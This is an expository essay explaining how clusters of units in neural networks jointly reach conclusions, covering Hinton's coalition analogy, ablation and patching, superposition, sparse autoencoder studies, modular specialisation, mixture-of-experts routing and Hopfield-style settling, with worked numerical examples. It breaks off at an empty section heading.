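# How clusters of neurons jointly produce conclusions, and how this differs from reasoning over explicit symbols

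## Neurons, activations and the idea of a coalition

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a new number. No single unit contains a rule such as "anything with feathers is a bird", yet the network as a whole can label a photograph, translate a sentence or answer an arithmetic question. In symbolic AI, an older approach modeled on logic, programmers wrote down premises and rules for manipulating expressions, and the computer derived conclusions from them one step at a time. Cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over how deep the difference between the two approaches is, partly because the human brain seems to do both. It is a network of neurons, but people can also follow explicit rules, as they do in long division.

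Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, explained neural networks to the comedian Jon Stewart on the podcast *The Weekly Show* in October 2025. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript, and the captions reproduced in Ludditus' blog post *One more interview with Geoffrey Hinton* give the main passage in nearly the same words. Hinton said that all a neuron can do is sometimes go "ping", and whether it does depends on which other neurons are pinging. Each incoming ping counts as votes for or against, and the strength of the connection determines how many. The brain learns mainly by changing those strengths. When Stewart remarked that this sounded almost social, Hinton agreed: "It's very like political coalitions." The neurons in one group make one another more likely to ping. Those in a rival group do the same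 for one another and make the first group less likely to ping. On this account, the concept of a spoon is one such group pinging together.

Literally, a vote is a number that goes into a sum, and a *coalition* is a set of neurons with positive connections to each other and negative connections to the members of rival sets. Coalitions overlap. Hinton said that most of the neurons that ping for a spoon also ping for a fork, and that the coalitions for cat and dog share the neurons for being animate, being hairy and perhaps being a pet. He was describing the brain, and he was tentative on some points. When Stewart asked whether some members ping for general categories and others only for specific ones, Hinton called it a sensible theory but said nobody really knows. The related phrase "a collaboration between clusters of neurons" comes from a StarTalk interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.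 Co-host Gary O'Reilly offered it as a summary, and Hinton accepted it. A *cluster* in this loose sense is any group of units that act together, but researchers use the word in several different ways.

### A unit that detects an edge

Hinton's standard example is a network that decides whether a picture shows a bird. He explains it in several interviews, including *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, with Mounk. The input is a grey-scale picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, or a million numbers. A single number is nearly useless as evidence, because the bird may be black or white, an ostrich close up or a seagull far away. The first useful thing to extract is a short piece of edge, where the picture is brighter on one side than on the other.

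Take six pixels, a column of three on the left and a column of three on the right. A *unit*, the artificial version of a neuron, has a connection from each of them. Every connection has a *weight*, a positive or negative number that multiplies whatever comes through it. The unit's net input is the sum of the products:

net input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₆w₆

Here *a* is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for dark to 1 for bright, and *w* is the weight of its connection. Suppose each left pixel has a weight of +1, each right pixel has a weight of −1, and the unit fires only if the sum reaches a threshold of 2. When the left column is bright and the right column is dark, the sum is 3 and the unit fires. When all six pixels are equally bright, the positive and negative terms cancel to 0 and the unit does not fire. A lower-contrast edge, with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, gives 2.7 − 0.3 =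 2.4, so the unit still fires. With 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, the sum is only 0.6 and the unit does not fire, even though there is an edge.

No single pixel can bring the unit to its threshold, because a bright pixel on the left adds at most 1. It takes at least two, and bright pixels on the right can cancel them. This is about the smallest joint decision a network can make. The all-or-nothing threshold is a simplification. Most modern units output a graded number that rises with the net input, and training depends on this gradation because it works by tracing the effect of very small changes.

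### From edges to a bird

One edge detector covers one spot, one orientation and one scale, so a working system needs millions of them. They form a *layer*, and the list of its units' values at one moment is its *activation vector*. In Hinton's design, a unit in the next layer has positive weights from three bits of edge that slope down and three that slope up to meet them at a point. This shape might be a beak, but it might equally be an arrowhead or the corner of a table. Another unit in that layer responds to a rough ring of edges, which could be an eye or a button. A third layer combines a possible beak with a possible eye in the right relative position, which is fair evidence of a bird's head. The final "bird" unit takes input from the units for heads, feet and wing tips.

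Strictly speaking, this network has no coalitions. Activity runs one way, from the pixels to the answer, so the beak unit and the eye unit both feed the head unit but do not excite each other. A coalition needs mutual support, which requires connections that loop back, as in the brain and some artificial networks. Such loops also let rival groups compete until one prevails.

Networks need intermediate layers to compute some logical operations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that threshold units can compute logical operations. With two inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 2 gives "and", and a threshold of 1 gives "or". Networks are therefore capable of logic, so their difference from symbolic AI must lie elsewhere. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network whose inputs connect straight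 to its output cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Each input alone must make the unit fire, so both weights must be at least as large as the threshold *t*. The unit must not fire when neither input is on, so *t* must be greater than 0. Both inputs together then supply at least 2*t*, which is more than *t*, so the unit fires when it should not.

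A hidden layer, which sits between input and output, overcomes this limitation. One hidden unit can compute "or" and another "and". If the output unit has a weight of +1 from the first and −1 from the second, with a threshold of 1, it fires only when exactly one input is on. Together, the three units compute a function that none of them could compute from the inputs alone.

Hinton describes wiring a network by hand only to show what learning has to produce. In practice a programmer starts with small random weights, so the network initially gives every picture about a 50% chance of being a bird. A program then shows it labelled pictures and compares each output with the right answer. Suppose the network gives 55% to "bird" for a picture of a bird. Backpropagation works backwards from the 45-point error, using calculus to find for every weight at once whether a small increase would reduce or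 enlarge the error. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, which might turn 55% into 55.001%, and repeats this over many examples. Hinton told Mounk that testing the weights one at a time would also work, but would take billions of years. He says the trained network contains edge detectors, something like beak and eye detectors, and units whose function is very hard to make out. People write the learning procedure, but nobody programs the resulting system, as he points out in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024.

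### The parts of a language model

Much of the recent evidence about how networks reach conclusions comes from language models, most of which are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an activation vector. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors; Hinton's example is "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token's position has a running vector, called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so a late layer receives the sum of the earlier layers' contributions.

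Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of *attention heads*, which carry information from one position to another. Each head divides a total weight among the current token and all earlier ones, using criteria fixed by training, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream at the current position. In a text that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the last word can carry forward the information that the subject, "keys", is plural, which makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. The second part is a block of ordinary units, much like those in the bird network, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

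The basic training task is *next-token prediction*. The model receives the beginning of a document, and backpropagation adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. No one has to label the data, because the document already contains the answer. A crude predictor could look up in a table of phrases that "fish and" usually precedes "chips". Hinton told Mounk that a neural network instead turns the words into active features, which interact to activate the features of the next word. Developers usually train the model further afterwards, for instance on people's ratings of its answers.

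### Ablation and patching

A unit that becomes active whenever a picture shows a bird may play no part in recognising birds. It may respond to the sky behind them. To find out whether the unit contributes, researchers have to intervene in the network. *Ablation* removes a component's activity, for example by setting it to zero, and *patching* replaces the activity with values recorded while the same network processed a different input. In both cases, the researcher then observes the effect on the output. The "exclusive or" network is small enough to show how this works.

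| Inputs | "Or" unit | "And" unit | Output | Output after ablating the "and" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating the "and" unit changes only the last row. The network now computes plain "or", which shows that the unit was keeping the output off when both inputs were on. To patch the unit, we record its value of 1 on the inputs 1, 1, then run the network on 1, 0 and insert that value. The sum at the output unit drops from 1 to 0 and the output switches off, although the input is still 1, 0.

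A spare unit with the same incoming weights and threshold as the "and" unit, but no connection to the output, would be active on exactly the same occasions. Their activations would correlate equally with the output, so observing them couldn't show which unit affects it. An intervention such as ablation could, because removing the spare unit would not change the output.

Results are harder to interpret in large networks. Removing a component can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a wrong answer may reflect that disturbance more than the component's usual role. Patching reduces this problem because it inserts values that the network does produce, though the combination may still be unusual. Ablation can also hide a component's contribution, because the output may stay the same if another component does the same work.

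### Hebb's assemblies and the 1986 volumes

Hinton's coalitions go back to the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Hebb proposed that a frequently repeated stimulus slowly builds a "cell assembly", a diffuse group of brain cells that tend to excite one another. Middlesex University's *Cell Assemblies (CAs)* explains that once a few members are active they activate the rest, and the activity can continue long after the stimulus has stopped. In Huyck and Passmore's example, the same assembly becomes active when a person sees an orange and when the person only thinks about one. Hebb also described thinking as the activation of one assembly after another, an early attempt to explain a train of thought in terms of groups of neurons.

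To explain how assemblies form, Hebb suggested that the connection between two cells grows stronger when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. Modellers turned this into a formula in which the change in a weight equals the product of the two units' activities and a small constant called the learning rate. If activities are never negative, this rule can only strengthen connections. Hinton told Stewart that when people simulated it, the connections all became very strong and every neuron pinged at once, which he likened to a seizure. Later rules avoid this by basing the change on an error, so that if a unit is more active than it should have been, the weights from its active inputs go down.

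Error-driven learning in networks with hidden layers became widely known in 1986, along with the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which revived the use of neural networks as models of the mind. In the opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton ask why people are smarter than machines when they are neither quicker nor more precise. People are better at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language and retrieving the right memory for the context, all tasks in which many weak clues have to constrain one another at the same time. The volumes proposed that large numbers of units working in parallel are suited to such tasks. The machines of 1986 could not demonstrate this on real photographs, and Hinton now estimates that data and computing power each fell short by a factor of roughly a million.

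This approach has always suited perception better than deliberate reasoning. In the StarTalk interview, Hinton responds with an analogy from physics. A gas heats up when someone compresses it, and the explanation lies in the motion of atoms, which look nothing like the gas laws. He suggests that activity in a network underpins conscious symbol processing in the same way, though the two are very different. He also told Stewart that slow and effortful thought "can also be done with pings". The analogy does not provide a mechanism, however. It leaves open how clusters of units reach a conclusion together when no unit has reached it alone, and how that process relates to thinking in explicit steps that a person could write down and check.

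## What counts as a cluster of neurons

Researchers use "cluster" and similar terms for at least five different things, and a claim that is true of one can be false of another. Hebb's *cell assembly* is a group of neurons that excite one another. A *distributed pattern* is a list of activity levels across many units, such as the activation vector that a picture of a cat produces. The units need not be connected to each other. A *direction* is a fixed set of proportions among the units' activity levels. If a network represents plurality as a direction, adding activity in those proportions makes the activation vector represent plurality more strongly. Some subsets of directions have their own names, such as the J-space, which holds what a language model is disposed to put into words.

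A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections through which they compute something, such as the "or" and "and" units that jointly compute "exclusive or". A *module* is either a group of units more densely connected to each other than to units outside the group, or a group specialised for one kind of task. A group can meet one definition without meeting the other. An *expert* is a block of units that engineers build as a separate part of a mixture-of-experts model. A small component called the router sends each token to only a few of the experts.

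| Kind of cluster | Which units belong | Overlap with other clusters | Intervention that would show it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell assembly | Those that learning has tied together; membership drifts as learning goes on | Yes, one neuron can serve several | Stimulate some members and see whether the rest switch on; weaken the internal connections and see whether this stops |
| Distributed pattern or direction | All of them, to different degrees; the proportions stay fixed after training | Almost complete | Add, remove or patch the direction, and compare with a random direction of the same size |
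| Circuit | Depends on the task and on the cut-off for importance | Yes | Ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives; then ablate its parts and connections |
| Module | Depends on the measure and the threshold | Partial | Ablate it and compare the damage on its own tasks with the damage on others |
| Expert | Fixed by the designers | No shared units, though several experts may handle the same subject | Set its output to zero and leave the router alone |

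Of the five kinds of cluster, only the expert has a boundary specified by the network's architecture. Researchers have to identify clusters of the other four kinds, and much of the disagreement in this field is about whether they have succeeded.

### One unit per concept, or many

In a group of six units, "cat" might produce the pattern (1,1,1,1,0,0) and "dog" the pattern (1,1,1,0,1,0). Each concept has four active units, and they share three, much as Hinton's spoon and fork do. The usual measure of similarity between two patterns is *cosine similarity*, the sum of their unit-by-unit products divided by the product of their lengths. Here the sum is 3 and each length is √4 = 2, so the similarity is 3/4, or 0.75.

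The overlap between cat and dog determines how much of what the network learns about cats carries over to dogs. Suppose a seventh unit represents "needs a vet" and is trained to respond to cats. If the learning rule divides the change equally among the active inputs, each of cat's four units gets a weight of 0.25, and the seventh unit's net input for a cat is 1. For a dog, which the network has never seen paired with a vet, the net input is already 0.75 because dog shares three of cat's four units.

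If the seventh unit stands for purring, the same transfer is a mistake. The correction subtracts 0.75 from the net input for dog, again in equal parts. This brings dog to 0, as it should, but three of the four changed weights are shared with cat, so cat drops to 0.44. If training alternates between the two lessons, the weights eventually settle at 1/7 on each shared unit, 4/7 on cat's own unit and −3/7 on dog's, which gives exactly 1 for cat and 0 for dog.

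The alternative is to give each concept its own unit, with cat as (1,0,0,0,0,0) and dog as (0,1,0,0,0,0). Their similarity is 0, so what a network learns about dogs neither carries over to cats nor disrupts what it has learned about them. In his notes on Hinton's 1986 paper on distributed representations, João Batalha traces this *localist* view to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed that the brain might use highly selective neurons to reduce redundancy. The caricature of this view is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when you see your grandmother. Six units can represent only six concepts this way, compared with fifteen in a distributed code where each concept activates four of the six. But the distributed code is ambiguous when two concepts are present together. In that code, cat and dog jointly switch on the first five units, and so would nine other pairs of patterns.

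The cat and dog patterns above were designed to overlap. Batalha points out that early network models often generalised well because researchers had likewise built the similarity into the input patterns by hand. Hinton wanted the network to learn its own codes. The spellings of "big" and "large" don't show that the words mean nearly the same thing, so a network that treats them alike must have learned similar internal codes for them.

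### More features than units

Learned codes can be even more crowded than this, with a layer storing more features than it has dimensions (one per unit). This is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as overlap between feature directions that still lets a single procedure read each feature back to within a chosen error.

In the smallest case, one unit represents two features, and its value is the first feature minus the second. The value is positive when only the first is present and negative when only the second is. Two readouts that replace negative numbers with zero can recover the features, one applied to the value and the other to the value with its sign flipped. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the unit's value is 0. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs,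 this happens on one input in 400, and the readouts still account for about 95% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout, which keeps negative numbers, can't exceed 50% however rare the features are.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in two dimensions, whose directions form a regular pentagon, so neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If two neighbours are both fully present, reading along the first gives 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of the correct 1, which may be tolerable. But if the two features are not neighbours, the angle is 144° and the reading is only 0.19, so the first feature appears nearly absent. This encoding works if few features are present at once.

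The number of directions that are orthogonal to within a fixed tolerance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of units has room for millions of features. The width needed to read those features back depends mainly on how many are active together. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows nearly as the square of that number, while a width proportional to it is enough for a more elaborate decoder.

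The idea became prominent in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that the networks learned to store more features than the layer had dimensions, and that whether a feature went into superposition changed abruptly, as in a phase transition. It also says that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks, and that Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in one. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) later found that the loss of similar toy models under strong superposition falls steadily as they get wider, following a power law. This is some indirect evidence of superposition in real networks, because large language models improve with size in a similar way.

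Superposition would explain why many single units respond to several unrelated things. If thousands of directions share the same units, each unit contributes to many of them. But units can also respond this way without superposition. Shi and colleagues show that if two features are at right angles, each on its own unit, rotating the whole code by 45° makes both units respond to both features, even though the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost.

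Even this harmless rotation changes the effect of ablating a unit. In the rotated code, a fully active first feature gives the two units the values (0.71, 0.71). Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 0.71), which reduces the first feature to 0.5 and activates the second, previously absent, at 0.5. Subtracting the first feature's direction would have removed that feature without activating the second. The natural parts of a network like this are directions through all the units rather than lists of units.

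### What sparse autoencoders recover

Nobody knows in advance which directions a trained network uses. The most popular tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation vector ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each *d* is a learned direction, each *z* is the amount of it present, and *b* is a constant. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. Training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once. Researchers hope that the description with the lowest penalty will be the one that uses the network's own features. Early dictionaries had entries that responded to DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

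Results since 2025 have been much less encouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller dictionaries are incomplete because they lack features that larger ones contain. They also found that entries in a large dictionary can often be broken down into combinations of entries from a small one, so those entries are not indivisible units.

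In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method finds the right features when those features are already known. They made artificial 100-dimensional activation vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variance, but one of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active entries per input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, it recovered 43%, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

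In a control experiment on real language models, autoencoders with part of their values frozen at random scored almost as well as fully trained ones on the standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a description in words predicts when a feature is active, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are the model's own.

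Some controls come out differently. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a transformer trained on chess moves, where the right answer is known from the position on the board. The best dictionaries rebuilt the board with a score of 0.85, while dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the transformer scored 0.01, so the method had found something that the network learned. But a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors labeled with the right answers, scored 0.98. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that probes also beat dictionaries at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Because of this and parallel studies, the team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the method's apparent successes with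 simpler baselines. Dictionaries still have some value for exploration because, unlike probes, they can be trained without specifying in advance what to look for.

The instability may be less damaging than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other features have weak effects individually, but together they cover the same small regions of the activation space each time. Different runs choose different directions within the same region. If so, the reproducible part is sometimes a *subspace*, the set of all mixtures of a few directions, rather than any particular direction in it.

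Intervening on a direction is not a conclusive test either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a direction has two components. One tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, like the spare "and" unit in the "exclusive or" network. The other affects the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction carries the first component's signal into the second, which changes the answer by a route the network never uses on its own.

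### Specialised groups in language models

Even if single units are often the wrong parts to study, a group of units might still be specialised for a subject. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists assign to different networks of the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

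They ranked the units by multiplying the difference in each unit's activity between the two inputs by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activity. The product estimates the effect of patching the unit, so one calculation covers millions of units. They kept the top 0.1% for each task. On average, two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these units, and two tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. To test the estimate directly, they patched one task's top units, replacing their activity with values from the other input of the pair, and measured how much accuracy fell on a different task.

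| Units came from | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing language units caused grammatical errors but largely spared the reasoning, while removing physical-reasoning units left the sentences well formed but made their conclusions wrong. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, had distinct units for language but not for each of the three kinds of reasoning, even though it represents the meanings of social and physical words. This makes it less likely that the groups merely reflect vocabulary.

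Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation keeps computations from interfering with one another, as in the cat and dog example, where learning about one damaged knowledge of the other. Saving energy could also explain specialisation in a brain, but these models' training doesn't penalise active units. The modules are a matter of degree, though. An overlap of 12.9% means that even two tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different top units. The modules are also only functional, since the units for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with no structural boundaries between them.

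*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested a method borrowed from brain imaging, which picks units by how much more strongly they respond to one kind of material than to another. Across 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, ablating units with low activity sometimes did more damage than ablating the chosen ones. Ablating units chosen for mathematics often hurt reasoning about other people's minds more than ablating the units chosen for that reasoning. These results may differ from Han and colleagues' because of how the units were selected, since a unit can respond strongly to some material without strongly affecting the output.

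The size of the group also matters. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the top 0.5% of units for grammatical agreement lowered accuracy by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With the top 5%, the figures were 15.17% and 12.72%, so random units of that number did nearly as much damage. Specialisation can also hold in only one direction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested for a *double dissociation* between Chinese and English, in which ablating each language's units hurts that language more than the other. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, but only five models showed the effect for both languages.

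*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a more general objection to this kind of evidence. Ablating a set of units can harm performance on a task even if the set leaves out other units that matter for it, and zeroing a few units with extreme values can harm performance on almost any task. The paper argues for using circuits instead, because a circuit has to be sufficient as well as necessary, meaning the model must still perform the task when little else is working.

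### Experts

The designers of a mixture-of-experts model divide some of its neurons into groups called experts, but these groups may not specialize by subject. In OLMoE, an open model that *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models* (2026) used for ablations, each mixture-of-experts layer has 64 experts, and a router selects 8 for each token. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight from the router. Some researchers have found that certain experts are selected more often for particular subjects, such as medicine or code, but others have found that routing mostly follows the identity of the token or its role in the sentence.

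In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why both camps have evidence. They scored the individual units inside the experts of six models by the size of their contribution to the layer's output, and selected the top 6.25% for each subject. The sets selected from two samples of text on the same subject shared 58–74% of their units, compared with 15–24% for samples on different subjects and about 6% expected for random sets.

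Most experts serve several subjects, and the specialised groups extend across experts. But for a given subject, just 13–23% of the experts hold 66–83% of the units specific to it, and the router tends to send those experts more text on that subject. The specialised groups that form in training are therefore correlated with the experts engineers defined, but not identical to them.

### Units in one layer cannot excite each other

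The coalition picture literally fits brains and recurrent networks such as Jordan's (1986) and Elman's (1990), which send activity back to earlier layers or to other units in the same layer. Batalha notes that Hinton's own 1986 network allowed neither kind of connection, and the bird network had neither as well.

Transformers obey the same restriction within a single pass. Leaving out some details, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, write the two steps of a layer like this:

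Y = Z + attention(Z)

Z′ = Y + units(Y)

*Z* holds the running vectors that enter the layer, one for each token. At any position, all the ordinary units read the same vector from *Y* and add their results to it. None of them receives another's output. If one unit in the layer responds to "Paris" and another to "capital city", neither can make the other more active, however often the two are active together, because there is no connection between them for Hebb's rule to strengthen.

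In a transformer, a unit's influence has to pass through later layers. Suppose two units in layer 10 each add 0.6 along a direction read by a unit in layer 11, which needs a total of 1 to respond. Neither is enough alone, but both together are. Another layer-10 unit can subtract from the same total. Units can therefore support the same conclusion or oppose each other's, but the layer-11 unit can't affect the units that activated it. Some direct competition occurs in the attention heads, where more weight on one token means less on the others.

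A stack of layers can also imitate, to some extent, how a recurrent network settles towards certain states, called attractors. Ferry and colleagues trained small three-layer transformers to fill in hidden squares on a board that contained simple objects. The squares of one object could hold quite different tokens, whose vectors started out different. In the intermediate layers, the vectors of tokens from the same object became more similar for a while, and manipulating these shared representations changed the network's predictions. The researchers describe these representations as attractors.

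In that model, every position can use information from every other, so two squares can influence each other over successive layers, which is fairly close to mutual support. In a typical language model, attention reaches only backwards, so a later word cannot change the vector of an earlier one. Activity at the end of a pass can affect the early layers only through the next token.

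## How clusters jointly arrive at an output

The units in Hinton's coalitions support each other, which requires connections that run in both directions. A transformer has no such connections within a single forward pass, but its units can still produce an answer together. Clusters can add up separate pieces of evidence, and later layers can build new features from those that earlier layers computed.

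### Adding up evidence

Suppose a picture is as likely to show a bird as not, and three clusters respond to a beak, a wing tip and a foot. Each of these shapes turns up twice as often in pictures of birds as in other pictures. If the shapes also occur independently of one another within both kinds of picture, each one doubles the odds. Together they give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%, although none of them alone gives more than 67%. A unit adds its inputs rather than multiplying them, but adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying odds:

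log-odds of "bird" = b + c₁ + c₂ + c₃

*b* is the log-odds before any evidence, which is 0 for even odds. Each *c* is one cluster's contribution, here ln 2 = 0.69. The sum is 2.08, which the function 1/(1 + exp(−2.08)) converts back to a probability of 89%.

The calculation goes wrong if the clusters aren't independent. Two clusters that respond to the same beak would give odds of 4 to 1 when the right odds are 2 to 1. Training reduces this error by shrinking their weights, for instance by halving both. How much a cluster contributes therefore depends partly on what the other clusters supply.

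A language model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and many units add to or subtract from each score. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. One group of features, active because of the words "plays" and "sport", raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another group, active because of Jordan's name, leads to features that raise basketball's score and lower football's. Suppressing either group had a large effect on basketball's score but a smaller one on the other group, as we would expect if the two contribute in parallel.

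### Settling through support and competition

When connections run both ways, a unit's output can change the inputs that produced it. The physicist John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hinton, showed in 1982 why such a network need not go round in circles. He assigned every state of the network a number, its *energy*:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − Σ bᵢsᵢ

The first sum runs over all pairs of units and the second over single units. Each *s* is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, *w* is the weight between two units, and *b* is the outside evidence for a unit. Energy is low when units that support each other are on together and the evidence favours them. The network updates one unit at a time, switching it on if its net input is positive and off if it is negative. Switching a unit on changes the energy by minus its net input, so every change of state lowers the energy. There are finitely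 many states, so the network must eventually stop changing. The proof requires the weight between two units to be the same in both directions.

An example network has four units in two clusters, A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. The weight is +2 between units in the same cluster and −2 between units in different clusters. The units' evidence terms are 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, in order. With only A on, the energy is −2 − (1 − 0.5) = −2.5. With only B on, it is −2 − (0.5 − 0.5) = −2.0. The table gives each unit's net input in three states.

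| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All off | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Only A on | 3 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Only B on | −3 | −4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 |

In the last two rows every active unit has a positive net input and every inactive unit a negative one, so both states are stable. A is the better conclusion because its energy is lower, but the network may not reach it. With all units off, only units 1 and 3 can switch on, and whichever the network updates first determines the outcome. If unit 3 is first, the net input to unit 1 drops from 1 to −1, so unit 1 stays off even though it has the strongest evidence of the four. Unit 4 then switches on despite the evidence against it, because unit 3 supports it, and the network settles in B. If the update order is random, the network ends up in B half the time.

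Updating all four units at once is worse. From the all-off state, units 1 and 3 switch on together, then inhibit each other and switch off again. The network repeats this cycle forever.

In the 1980s Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added noise to this design and called the result a *Boltzmann machine*. Each unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−net input/T)), where the temperature *T* sets the amount of noise. After running long enough, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). At a temperature of 1, A is exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as probable as B. The network spends about 43% of its time in A, 26% in B and the rest in mixed or incomplete states. The two clusters have equally strong internal support, so the log-odds between them equal the difference in their total evidence, which is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. In this case noisy settling gives the same relative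 odds as adding up the evidence for each whole interpretation.

Lowering the temperature to 0.25 would make A 7.4 times as probable, but the network could take far longer to reach those proportions. When B is on, an update switches unit 4 off 18% of the time at a temperature of 1 and only about 0.25% of the time at a temperature of 0.25. The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and reduce it slowly.

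The classic application to human thought is James McClelland and David Rumelhart's interactive activation model of reading, published in 1981. It has units for strokes, for letters in each of four positions, and for four-letter words. Units for letters and for the words that contain them excite each other, while units for competing words inhibit one another. Suppose a blot covers part of the last letter of WORK, so that the visible strokes fit K and R equally well. The other three letters activate the unit for WORK, which sends activity back to K. WORR isn't a word, so R gets no matching support, and the unit for K becomes more active than the unit for R.

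This feedback explains why people identify a briefly displayed letter more accurately in a word than on its own. It also explains why they do well at identifying letters in MAVE, which isn't a word. The units for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE all become partly active, and together they support the letters they share with MAVE.

Whether people settle in this way is disputed. In 1989 the psychologist Dominic Massaro argued that TRACE, a related model of speech perception, combined context with sound in the wrong way, because its choices, unlike people's, didn't fit a simple combination of independent evidence. McClelland replied in 1991 that adding noise to the processing removed the discrepancy, much as noise makes the four-unit network's choices reflect the evidence. Dennis Norris and colleagues argued in 2000 that speech recognition never needs feedback, because a later decision stage can combine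 the evidence from words and sounds. Settling and adding up evidence can produce very similar behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the system to tell them apart.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

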